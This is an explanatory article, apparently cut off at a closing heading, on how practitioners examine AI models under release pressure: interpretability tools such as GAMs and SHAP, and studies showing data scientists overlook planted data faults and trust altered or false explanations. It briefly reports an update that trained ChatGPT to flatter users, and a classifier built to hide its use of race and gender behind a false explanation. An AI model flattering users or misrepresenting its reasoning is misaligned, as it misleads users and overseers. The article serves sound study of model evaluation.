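# Human-centred AI development: how teams examine models under pressure to release them

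## What is model understanding, and what does it compete with before a release?

Human-centred AI development is an approach to building AI systems in which people judge a tool or process by what its users do with it. A chart that would help an ideal reader has little value if the engineers who receive it only glance at it. Much of the work in this field concerns model understanding, which means knowing what a model has learned, why it gives its outputs, and where it fails, well enough to decide whether to release it.

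A model here is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from hand-written rules, so its makers have to examine it to find out what is in it. They do this under deployment pressure, meaning the deadlines, competition, targets and expectations that push a team to release a model sooner. Practitioners are the people who build, test or ship models for a living. Some are data scientists working alone on a table with a few thousand rows. Others work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, on the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a finding about the first group may well not hold for the second.

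### From training to release

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a convenient model to follow because the company published a long account of its testing. According to the *System Card* (2026), training began with text from the public web, from third parties and contractors, and from users who had opted in. The engineers who assemble such a collection can examine what a model will learn from, but they also have to filter the text, remove duplicates and deliver it so that training can start.

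A second phase, post-training, turns the result into an assistant. Part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an update that made the model flatter users, describes the same step for ChatGPT, whose reward signals cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The people who choose and weight those signals are well placed to notice when a reward trains the wrong behaviour, but their job is also to raise the scores.

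Anthropic began testing Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities before the model was finished. It tested several snapshots saved during training, including versions without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better on biology and others on cybersecurity, so the company used the highest score any of them reached. Three specialist teams wrote up the findings, and a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the report. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the company's safety policy then decided which safeguards the release required. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, also ran their own tests.

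Many people had a chance to examine Opus 4.6, but Anthropic says its staff were "under time pressure" when they used the model itself to debug the software that was testing it. The system card warns that teams in this position may accept code changes they do not fully understand, though Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with this model.

OpenAI then runs a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and staff compare their reactions with everyone else's. This test shows what users like, which is useful to a product manager but only loosely related to what the model has learned.

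For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and software. They sorted the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders design and test the model and connect it to the company's data. Breakers, such as physicians, legal auditors and product managers, know the subject well enough to see when a model is wrong, though they often know little about machine learning. Product managers also set the business goals that the model must meet. Consumers act on the outputs, as a bank employee does when a model scores a loan application. Breakers can be useful before any model exists. Four interviewees who worked in finance stressed the need for business analysts' views early on, when builders define the inputs for a credit model. One person may hold more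 than one of these roles, so the person looking for faults may also be responsible for releasing the model.

### Measuring, explaining and looking for failures

Evaluation, in the narrow sense, means running a model on chosen tasks and scoring the results, though people often use the word for everything that happens between training and release. Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks that human engineers had confirmed to be solvable. That score measures performance, but it doesn't show what the unsolved problems have in common, if anything. A high score can also overstate a model's ability. Opus 4.6 got 99.8% on a 2025 mathematics competition, and Anthropic suspected that leaked answers in the training data had inflated the figure.

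Interpretability is how far a model allows people to find out why it gives an output. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard definition, the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". An interpretability tool is software that shows which inputs or internal features drive a model's outputs. For a loan model, it might produce a bar chart of how much the applicant's income, debts and age each affected the decision. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers traced patterns of activity inside the network and tried to connect them to particular behaviours.

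Teams also search for failures, for example through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Hong and colleagues found that model builders also write test cases with a known right answer and look for "edge cases" where the model might behave oddly. Testers can find a failure without knowing its cause, and even a perfect explanation of one prediction may teach an analyst nothing about untested inputs. Good performance figures do not substitute for finding failures or explaining predictions. Deciding on a release takes some of all three, although only performance measurement reliably produces a number to present at the launch meeting.

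### Glass-box models and post-hoc explanations

There are two broad ways to explain a model. One is to build a glass-box model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. The other is to build whichever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to it, which gives a post-hoc explanation.

The glass-box model that matters most in the experiments with practitioners is the generalised additive model, or GAM, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) gives its form:

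g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns one input into a contribution. The function g adjusts the scale, for instance when the outcome is a probability. Adding 5 to a curve and subtracting 5 from the constant wouldn't change any prediction, so the convention is to shift each curve to average zero over the population.

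In an invented example, a GAM predicts yearly income in thousands of dollars from age, education and weekly hours. The outcome is an amount of money, so g leaves it unchanged. The average prediction is 40. For a 45-year-old with a master's degree who works 50 hours a week, the age curve adds 6, the education curve adds 14 and the hours curve adds 5. The prediction is 40 + 6 + 14 + 5 = 65, and that sum is the model's entire calculation. An analyst can plot the three curves, and a spike in the age curve at one birthday would be a reason to check the data.

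Many models have no such curves. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of a large number of decision trees, each of which may combine several inputs, and a neural network is harder still to read. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is a post-hoc method for such cases. It takes one prediction and divides its difference from the average prediction among the inputs. The procedure starts from the average, as if nothing were known about the person, then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. It does this for every possible order and averages the moves. In symbols, input i receives

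φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs, v(S) is the expected prediction once the inputs in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction with the factorials is just the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

For the same person and GAM, if the three inputs vary independently, revealing age moves the expectation from 40 to 46, revealing education then moves it to 60, and revealing hours moves it to 65. Each input causes the same change in the other five orders, because each curve depends on only one input. SHAP therefore assigns 6 to age, 14 to education and 5 to hours, which add up to 25, the difference between this prediction and the average. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that this agreement holds for all GAMs without interactions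 between inputs.

Now suppose a second model adds a further 6 when somebody has a master's degree and works 50 hours, and that this extra averages out to zero as long as either fact is unknown. The prediction rises to 71. The extra 6 appears when the second of the two facts is revealed, which is education in three of the six orders and hours in the other three, so each gets half of it.

| | GAM: contribution | GAM: SHAP value | Model with the combination: SHAP value |
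|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Age 45 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Master's degree | +14 | +14 | +17 |
| 50 hours a week | +5 | +5 | +8 |
| Prediction | 65 | 65 | 71 |

The last column adds up correctly, but a reader who sees +8 for hours cannot tell that 3 of it depends on the degree, and might reasonably conclude that long hours add 8 for anybody. SHAP is working as intended here, but it gives one number per input, which cannot show the effect of a combination. Real cases are more complicated because age and education do not vary independently, and because the exact calculation for many inputs is so large that software usually approximates it.

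For tables of data, the usual objection to glass-box models, lower accuracy, is weaker than many people assume. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) compared a modern GAM, the Explainable Boosting Machine, with standard alternatives on five datasets, measuring the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On census data about who earns more than $50,000, the GAM scored 0.928, level with the boosted-tree model LightGBM and just ahead of another, XGBoost, at 0.922. On credit-card fraud it scored 0.975, slightly behind XGBoost at 0.981. All the models ran on default settings, so the small gaps should not carry much weight, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) also describes the method's accuracy as comparable to that of the best black-box models. With hundreds of inputs, however, even a glass-box model becomes hard to understand.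 A GAM also cannot replace a large language model, because free text does not come as a short list of meaningful inputs with one curve each, so the largest developers have to work with explanations after the fact.

Either kind of explanation can mislead its reader. Over-reliance means accepting an AI output or an explanation when it is wrong. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that explanations make end users more likely to accept an output whether or not it is correct. They give the example of a doctor using a diagnostic model. The explanation lists the symptoms that mattered most to the prediction but omits that the model had little training data for the patient's group. Improving the chart of symptoms would not fix that, so they want designers to start from the person using the explanation.

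### Stopping at good enough

People rarely examine anything exhaustively. In the 1950s, the social scientist Herbert Simon argued that economists should study how people make decisions with limited time, information and attention, instead of assuming that they are perfectly informed and have unlimited powers of calculation. He called his approach bounded rationality. People with these limits often satisfice, which means they stop at the first answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. For example, a driver might take the first free parking space within a short walk of the shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls the threshold, here the longest walk the driver would accept, an aspiration level.

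This is often sensible. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would be foolish to compute it if the computation cost more than the prize. But the driver soon learns how long the walk is, while a practitioner who accepts the first plausible reading of a chart may never learn that it was wrong.

Kaur and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived. Cutting the fare from about $53 to $10 seems likely to flip that prediction, since cheap tickets went with lower decks, and it does. Raising the age to 70 seems just as likely to flip it, but doesn't, because this passenger was travelling first class. Someone who stops at the first plausible answer will be right or wrong depending on which one came to mind.

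### The competing objectives

Before a release, a team usually has at least six things to deliver, and they do not all come with a number.

| Objective | What the team can count |
|---|---|
| Release date | Days |
| Score on the headline metric | Accuracy, or the result on a well-known benchmark |
| Cost | Money, staff hours and computing time |
| User satisfaction | Thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers, usage |
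| Safety | Results of tests that can block a launch, failures found by red teams |
| Understanding | No agreed unit |

When machine-learning teams have several measures and no sound way to combine them, they often maximise one and require the rest only to be good enough. For example, a team might maximise accuracy while keeping false alarms and running time within set limits. This works for anything measured numerically, but understanding has no such measure, so teams can't set a limit for it and may leave it out of the trade-off without deciding to.

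Researchers have tried to measure understanding with a number. Hong and colleagues mention two attempts, which timed how long people take to predict a model's output and checked how far a model's explanations overlap with human annotations. Each captures one narrow task. A deeper difficulty is that understanding is held by particular people, so nobody can reproduce it by rerunning a test overnight, as they can with a benchmark score. Two colleagues can look at the same charts and come away with different beliefs about the model, and when one of them changes jobs, the team loses what that person knew. Gaps in understanding are also hard for a team to notice because, until the failure appears, a team that has overlooked one has the same evidence as a team with no failure to find.

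Safety shares some of this difficulty. Anthropic wanted to rule out that Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's whole job, but the model had already passed most of the task-based thresholds meant to settle the question. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. Still, safety has its own place in the release process. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) divides pre-release testing into seven areas, most of them about safety and one about capabilities. Understanding is not one of them, and the study of the models' internal workings appears inside the alignment assessment, as a check on how far to trust that assessment's other results. All this testing has to fit into the time before launch, which has shrunk at some of the largest developers.

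## Do data scientists notice when an explanation makes no sense?

More time before a launch helps only if the people examining a model notice its faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether practitioners do. They watched eleven data scientists use interpretability tools on a model with known problems, then surveyed 197, showing about half of them deliberately scrambled charts.

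To keep the exercise realistic, the researchers first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their daily work. They then planted the six kinds of problem they heard about in a single task. The data came from the 1994 US census and included each person's age, education and occupation, and whether they earned more than $50,000. Each of the eleven participants received the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one tool. Six had a generalised additive model (GAM) and five had SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. Participants explored freely and then answered ten questions. Six of the questions were about the planted problems, so that the researchers could count how many were detected.

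| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | Age changed to 38 for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Data out of date | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal workers split among three names for the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, in two formats | 3 of 11 |
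| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into bands of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90 or more | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug from | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The scoring generously counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more testing, as finding a problem. Even so, participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems (2.6 according to the counts in the table). The question strongly hinted at the two problems that most participants found, since people could doubt whether a model from 1994 would still work even without seeing a chart. The other four problems were in the data, and the eleven participants found them 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

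### The spike at age 38

A common way to fill in a missing value is to use the column's average. Kaur and colleagues simulated a bad case of this by changing the age of one in ten of the people who earned more than $50,000 to 38, the average in the data. Because they altered only high earners, the data now contained too many well-paid 38-year-olds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 250 people in a dataset really are 38, and 100 of them (40%) are high earners. The dataset has 2,500 high earners in all, so the alteration affects 250 of them and moves about 240 to age 38, since about ten were already 38. Now 340 of the 490 people listed as 38 are high earners, or 69%. A model trained on this data will predict a jump in income at 38 and a fall at 39, which will appear as a spike in its age chart.

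Being 38 should not sharply raise a person's income, and four participants had some doubt about the spike at that age. Another, who was using the GAM, noted that 38 seemed to have the largest positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A participant using SHAP ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with the chart, wrote "All's good!" and gave a confidence rating of 7 out of 7. But the test used the same altered data as the model, so the agreement was not evidence that the data were right.

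Two participants made the opposite mistake and largely gave up on their tool. One of them asked whether readers were supposed to bring calipers, after noticing that different charts used different scales.

### Charts with the names rearranged

Observing eleven people in a notebook session cannot settle whether users respond to a chart's contents or merely to having a chart. The survey therefore used a manipulated explanation, one deliberately altered so that it no longer describes the model. Kaur and colleagues kept the bars in place and rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the inputs that contributed least appeared most important and those that contributed most appeared at the bottom. For example, if marital status had the longest bar and native country the shortest, the altered chart gave marital status's bar to native country. The researchers altered both the ranking for the whole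 model and the explanations of single predictions in this way.

Of the 197 respondents, 97 saw altered charts and 100 saw the real ones. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to the GAM or SHAP. They reused the same faulty data and models, including the spike, so every group had a model that warranted scrutiny. The researchers preregistered eight outcomes.

| Outcome | Altered charts compared with real ones | GAM compared with SHAP |
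|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the charts | No difference found | Higher with GAM |
| Confidence in own understanding | No difference found | Higher with GAM |
| Mental effort | No difference found | Lower with GAM |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference found | No difference found |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower | Lower with GAM when charts were altered |
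| Readiness to deploy | No difference found | No difference found |
| Voiced suspicion of the data or model | No difference found | No difference found |
| Voiced suspicion of the tool | No difference found | No difference found |

People did respond to the content of the charts, because those who saw the altered ones had clearly less confidence in the model. Oddly, they did not rate the explanations as any less reasonable, even though the explanations were the only thing the researchers had changed. Perhaps they assumed the chart showed the model accurately and blamed the model for what they saw. Their doubt made no detectable difference to their deployment ratings. Across all four groups, 14.2% gave a neutral rating and 18.3% a low one, which leaves about two thirds who thought the model more or less ready.

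The study found no difference between the groups, but it could have missed a small one. Each group had around a hundred people, and very few respondents wrote down any suspicions, which left little to compare. The deployment was also hypothetical, so nobody's loan or job depended on the answer, and real stakes might have made respondents more careful. Respondents could not run their own tests and saw only the results of commands that earlier participants had run. One respondent liked the performance figures and was content to "deploy it and see if it works", which is less risky if the first release goes to a small group of users.

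A simpler reason respondents were not suspicious is that most did not understand the charts. Each chart had an axis for a score showing how much an input contributes to the output. When asked what the score represented, 5.6% described it accurately for the charts of single predictions and 1.9% for each of the other two kinds of chart. Many others just repeated the axis title. About half got it wrong, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction or the person's recorded income group. They could still find the third-ranked input by reading down the list, but to judge whether its bar was suspiciously long, they needed some idea of what the length meant.

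GAM users did better on several measures and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were altered. Kaur and colleagues count this in favour of GAMs. But the study compared two software packages with different chart styles and different underlying models, so better-drawn charts might account for some of the gap.

Nobody at work is likely to shuffle the names on a chart on purpose, but ordinary data preparation can also produce a misleading ranking of inputs, though the effect is milder. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) shows that grouping ages into bands, or encoding race in a particular way, can change how important SHAP makes each input appear.

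All of this concerns tables with named columns. Researchers who trace activity inside a large language model work with quite different evidence, so the survey is a poor guide to how often they would be fooled.

### Who gave lower ratings

Kaur and colleagues also looked at how the more cautious respondents differed from the rest. They had not preregistered these analyses, so the results are exploratory. Respondents who had used machine learning for longer or who read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings. Those who found the explanations and the model reasonable gave higher ratings. A regression with these and several other measures accounted for 37% of the variation in ratings.

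More experience also went with less confidence in the explanations and in the model. The correlations were −0.17 and −0.27, which the researchers call strong but most statisticians would call weak, and some respondents didn't fit the pattern. One with two months of machine learning experience worried about the bump in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no red flags in altered charts.

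The survey did not measure the popularity of the tools, so the regressions do not include it. The evidence for its influence comes from a few remarks in the notebook sessions. One participant guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP values, but knew that SHAP was popular and assumed that the charts used these values for a reason. These remarks make the influence of popularity credible, but they do not show how common this reasoning is.

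### Why people find a story for an odd chart

Many respondents overlooked problems and even supplied reasons for them. One took the charts to mean that widowed people were more likely to have a good income, and reasoned that they were more likely to inherit. Another, who had the altered charts, saw a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a civilian spouse and being white at the top of the list and thought the combination made sense for a high earner.

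In *Sensible AI*, Kaur and colleagues explain this behaviour using sensemaking, the organisational theorist Karl Weick's account of how people deal with events that surprise them. Weick lists seven properties of sensemaking, and the most relevant here is that plausibility matters more to people than accuracy. People have more information than they can take in, so they filter it. When they have to decide, they can't tell whether their reading is accurate, only whether it is coherent. Once they have an explanation good enough to act on, they have little reason to look for a better one. This is close to satisficing, which Kaur and a partly different group of colleagues later tested in their 2024 experiment.

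*Sensible AI* describes a radiologist using software that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays and highlights the areas behind each prediction. The highlights cover parts of the lungs, which is reassuring, but also patches near the edge of the image that differ only because of how the X-ray was taken. The model has learned a coincidence in its training data. A radiologist who notices the patches might decide that the patient coughed and moved, and carry on. This is more likely if the explanation arrives with the prediction. In Weick's theory, people understand things by reflecting on them afterwards, and the radiologist has not yet formed a view to compare with the explanation.

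Weick also treats sensemaking as social. People reach conclusions with an audience in mind, even an imaginary one, and learn what counts as reasonable from those around them. This fits the remarks about popular tools, in which people relied on SHAP's popularity instead of checking it. It also fits the survey, in which some respondents said they would persuade a customer to accept the model by repeating the stories they had told themselves or by asking the customer to trust their judgement.

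The theory fits the evidence well, but *Sensible AI* argues from illustrative cases and does not claim that sensemaking caused the failures it describes. A theory that people can find a story for anything would also be hard to refute. A more testable version is that people accept an explanation when a story for it comes easily to mind, whether or not the explanation is true, and resist it when none does. Several experiments bear on this version, mostly with ordinary users rather than data scientists.

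### Empty reasons and false ones

The simplest test uses a placebo explanation, which has the form of a reason but no content. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. For small requests, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

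Eiband, Buschek and colleagues repeated this with a mock-up of a nutrition app and 30 people with IT backgrounds (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019). Participants had to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Nine people in the placebo group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten who saw real explanations and two who saw none. Four people in the placebo group and four with real explanations chose the salad, but nobody without explanations did. This difference between four and none is suggestive at best, because a split that lopsided would turn up in about one experiment in eleven even if explanations had no effect.

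A larger experiment found a smaller effect. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people learn to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. A useful explanation might be that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. The placebo version might be only that filing at 70 would bring the most benefit. In a later test, people given useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 in the placebo group and 2.9 among those given no explanation. The placebo group was just as satisfied with the software agent as the group given useful explanations, which suggests that an empty explanation can pass for a real one. But the placebo group was no more satisfied with the practice session than people given no explanation, although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted it would be.

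Visibly bad explanations can even make people trust a model less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that random explanations lowered people's trust in a middling classifier, but that people did not trust a very poor classifier whatever explanation came with it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a Eurovision song had won or lost. Those given plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked were less likely to follow it. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition about the songs, but probably few people have an intuition about what causes a bump in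 an age curve.

The most worrying result comes from a false explanation that looked the way its readers would want. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a classifier that used race and gender to label defendants as risky or not. Their explanation left out both and referred to prior jail terms and missed court dates instead. It could still match the classifier's predictions closely, because a rule that uses one input can imitate a rule that uses another when the two are correlated. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier's real rules.

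On this evidence, people do check explanations, but mostly against their own expectations rather than against the model. They therefore reject a meaningless heatmap but accept a false explanation that seems plausible. The altered census charts fell between these two cases because nearly every column in a census has some believable connection with income, which may be why respondents felt some doubt but seldom rejected anything.

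Language models can now also write commentary on explanation charts. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people such charts with and without commentary by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the commentary raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26, and the gain was largest for those who had seen the fewest such charts. The researchers did not test whether anybody understood the charts better. The extra trust may be deserved if the commentary was accurate, but the experiment cannot show whether it was deserved or came only from fluent writing.

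### Does expertise protect?

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists a notebook with Titanic passenger data, a trained model and a set of SHAP charts. After exploring it, participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, although more experienced respondents had been more cautious in the 2020 survey.

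Naqvi and colleagues attribute this more to working style than to ability. Novices went through every chart closely and remembered the details, while experts looked at one chart of each kind, skimmed the rest, and relied on hypotheses they had formed early. This explanation is plausible, but the gap is less than one question in ten, and with scores this spread out, two groups of this size would often differ by that much by chance. The result doesn't show that experts read such charts worse than novices, though it gives no support to the idea that they read them better.

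The charts in this study were also genuine, so trusting them was the right choice. Novices treated SHAP as the truth about the data and had no routine of their own to check it against. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, when it showed the opposite, and was satisfied that an individual prediction fitted the pattern. Experts were more cautious. They asked how the software calculated its values and often wrote their own code instead. But when they spotted something strange that came from the data or the model, several blamed SHAP, and only two traced the problem to its source. The 2020 survey respondents seem to have made the opposite mistake, losing confidence in the model when the fault was in the chart.

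In this study, "expert" in most cases meant someone who scored at least 67% on an AI literacy test. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the study doesn't show how someone with twenty years in the job would do. The first round of recruitment drew 400 people with high scores, but interviews showed that most of them knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study, so the researchers started again.

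Training in AI may bring its own reasons for misplaced trust. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without an AI background and found that both groups put unwarranted faith in explanations made of numbers. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), the trained group did so because they associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. The untrained group took their inability to follow the numbers as a sign that the system must be intelligent.

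The closest thing to an on-the-job test comes from fraud detection. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,735 case reviews by 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, who saw either no explanation or a chart based on one of eight variants of the calculation behind SHAP. The analysts were judging individual cases, not deciding whether to release a model. None of the variants reliably made their decisions more accurate, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half. After adjusting for case difficulty, the researchers found no sign that the professionals were more accurate than the other analysts.

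## Do interpretability tools make practitioners examine a model more closely?

The data scientists in the 2020 study all had an interpretability tool, so the results could not show how well they would have examined the model without one. Kaur and colleagues added that comparison in their 2024 experiment, which asked 119 practitioners five questions about a model of the same census data. Those without a tool spent several times as long on the questions and got more of them right.

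The participants were recruited through social media and mailing lists, and each received a $25 gift card. They had on average a little over three years' experience of machine learning. Everyone had a code notebook and answered the questions in a separate survey. One group of 24 people saw static charts of a GAM, and another of 25 saw static charts of SHAP values. Two more groups used interactive software that let them filter the data or edit a person's details and watch the prediction change. One group of 22 used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with a GAM, and the other, of 23, used Google's What-If Tool with SHAP.

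The other 25 people, the control group, had a boosted-tree model and no ready-made explanations. To plot the effect of age or explain a single prediction, they had to write code. Optional hints included some of the code and a link to a suitable package.

### One question and its five answers

The questions were about which input to remove from the model, which ages were most likely to go with a high income, what the model had predicted for a certain person (an income above $50,000), why it had misclassified another, and which change would flip a prediction. Each question had five possible answers.

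| Answer, paraphrased | Type |
|---|---|
| Above $50,000, because the positive influences outweigh the negative ones | Accurate |
| Above $50,000, because this person's details are ones that the charts link to higher income | Plausible and accurate |
| $50,000 or less, because the intercept has a large negative influence | Wrong, but visually plausible |
| $50,000 or less, because the person has never married | Wrong, but fits a common assumption |
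| $50,000 or less, because the negative influences outweigh the positive ones | Wrong |

People with a tool saw a bar chart of what influenced a prediction, with the prediction cropped out. The control group saw the chart only if they opened a hint.

An example with invented numbers shows how the chart could mislead. Suppose the intercept, which is the model's constant, contributes −1.5 and never having married contributes −0.8, while education adds 1.3, occupation 0.9 and working hours 0.7. The total is +0.6. In a model of this kind, a total above zero means that a high income is more likely than not, so the model predicts a high income. But the longest bar on the chart, the intercept's, points towards a low income, and someone who only glances at the chart may well choose the third answer.

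### Faster and less accurate

| Average per person | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the questions | 19.65 | 3.90 | 4.63 | 3.25 | 4.64 |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 4.47 | 4.72 |
| Hints used (out of 5) | 3.08 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.18 | 3.52 |

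Kaur and colleagues report that people with tools were 17% less accurate, meaning 17 percentage points. The control group answered about three in five questions correctly, and people with tools about two in five. Kaur and colleagues had preregistered ten predictions. All five about static charts held up, including that people using them would spend less time and effort and be less accurate. They had also predicted that interactive features would slow people down and improve their answers, but found support for neither.

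A score of 42% is close to chance. Two of the five answers to each question counted as correct, so somebody choosing at random would score 40% on average. The published counts can also be used to compare the kinds of answers people chose.

| Type of answer | No tool | Any tool | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Plausible and accurate | 4% | 17% | 20% |
| Plausible but wrong | 35% | 43% | 40% |
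| Wrong | 6% | 15% | 20% |

Kaur and colleagues interpret the popularity of plausible answers as a sign of satisficing. But people with tools chose these answers almost exactly 60% of the time, which random choice would also produce because three of the five options were plausible. They avoided the plainly wrong option slightly more often than chance would predict, so they probably weren't all guessing. Good decoys could also lower a fairly careful reader's score to this level. The answers alone don't show whether people stopped at the first attractive option or hardly looked. This matters in practice because better charts might help the first group, while the second mainly needs a reason to care.

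### Satisficing, surviving, or just less practice

Kaur and colleagues think that static and interactive tools failed for different reasons. People found the static charts easy and consistent with common sense, so they looked no further, which is known as satisficing. The interactive tools were tiring. One participant called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate", and another complained that the Explanation Dashboard needed too many clicks for one small change. Some of these users gave up on most of the features and looked only for confirmation of what they already believed, which the researchers call "surviving".

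The experiment is decent evidence that the tools were associated with worse answers in this task, but weaker evidence about why. Participants in the control group not only lacked a tool but also wrote their own code and read documentation far more often than the others. Writing a test requires deciding what to test, which may have taught them more about the model than a finished chart would. If so, people benefit from doing some of the analysis themselves, and a tool that left part of it to the user might do no harm.

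The control group also had some access to explanations. The hint for the question about predicted income contained the same sort of chart that the other participants saw immediately. Control participants opened an average of three of the five hints. Perhaps a chart is more useful to someone who has already struggled with the question and asked for help. But the hints can't account for the whole difference, because people with interactive tools opened even more of them and did no better than those with static charts.

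The times are also hard to interpret. The control group's standard deviation was 17.34 minutes, nearly as large as its average of 19.65 minutes. Times can't fall below zero, so a few very slow people must have pulled the average up, and a typical member of the group was probably quicker than that. Chance is still unlikely to explain such a large gap, but much of it may be time spent getting code to run rather than thinking about the model.

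Time and effort are only proxies for satisficing. A good tool should save both, and the speed looks like a problem only because accuracy dropped. Surviving, a state of high effort and little time, has less support than satisficing, because the researchers had chosen not to test for it and adopted it for the interactive tools after seeing the results.

Working without a dedicated tool is fairly realistic. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), an interview study, found that some practitioners debug with print statements, logs and small tests instead of automated tools. One preferred to refine code written by ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT this way has presumably become more common, and it could remove the work that seems to have helped the control group, although the experiment did not test this.

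### Does it help to be less confident?

In exploratory analyses, Kaur and colleagues also looked for characteristics associated with better answers. More accurate participants had less confidence in their answers (a correlation of −0.25) and in the notebook and tools (−0.28). They were more inclined to think the data contained errors (0.30) and less willing to use the data and model in practice (−0.28). These correlations are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

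People who rated their tools as easy to use put in less effort and opened fewer hints. Those who gave low ratings for ease of use chose more answers that were plausible and right, but also more wrong answers that fitted a common assumption.

These correlations do not justify making tools unpleasant or having managers undermine their staff's confidence. Participants gave these ratings after answering the questions, so noticing a fault in the data may have made someone both more accurate and more sceptical. The correlations also combine all five groups. The control group was more accurate and more cautious than the others, which alone could produce some of the pattern. The interactive tools had the lowest usability ratings but gave no advantage in accuracy.

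Experience made no detectable difference to satisficing overall, though people who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were slightly less likely to choose the answer that only looked right on the chart.

Based on these findings, Kaur and colleagues propose that tools should be "optimally effortful", meaning demanding enough to keep people writing code and asking questions, but not so tiring that they give up. They suggest that designers help users frame a question before exploring, and combine charts with coding. The control condition inspired the proposal, but the experiment did not include a tool designed this way. Other researchers have tested designs that deliberately add effort, mostly with people judging single AI outputs.

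### Transparent models and expensive bathrooms

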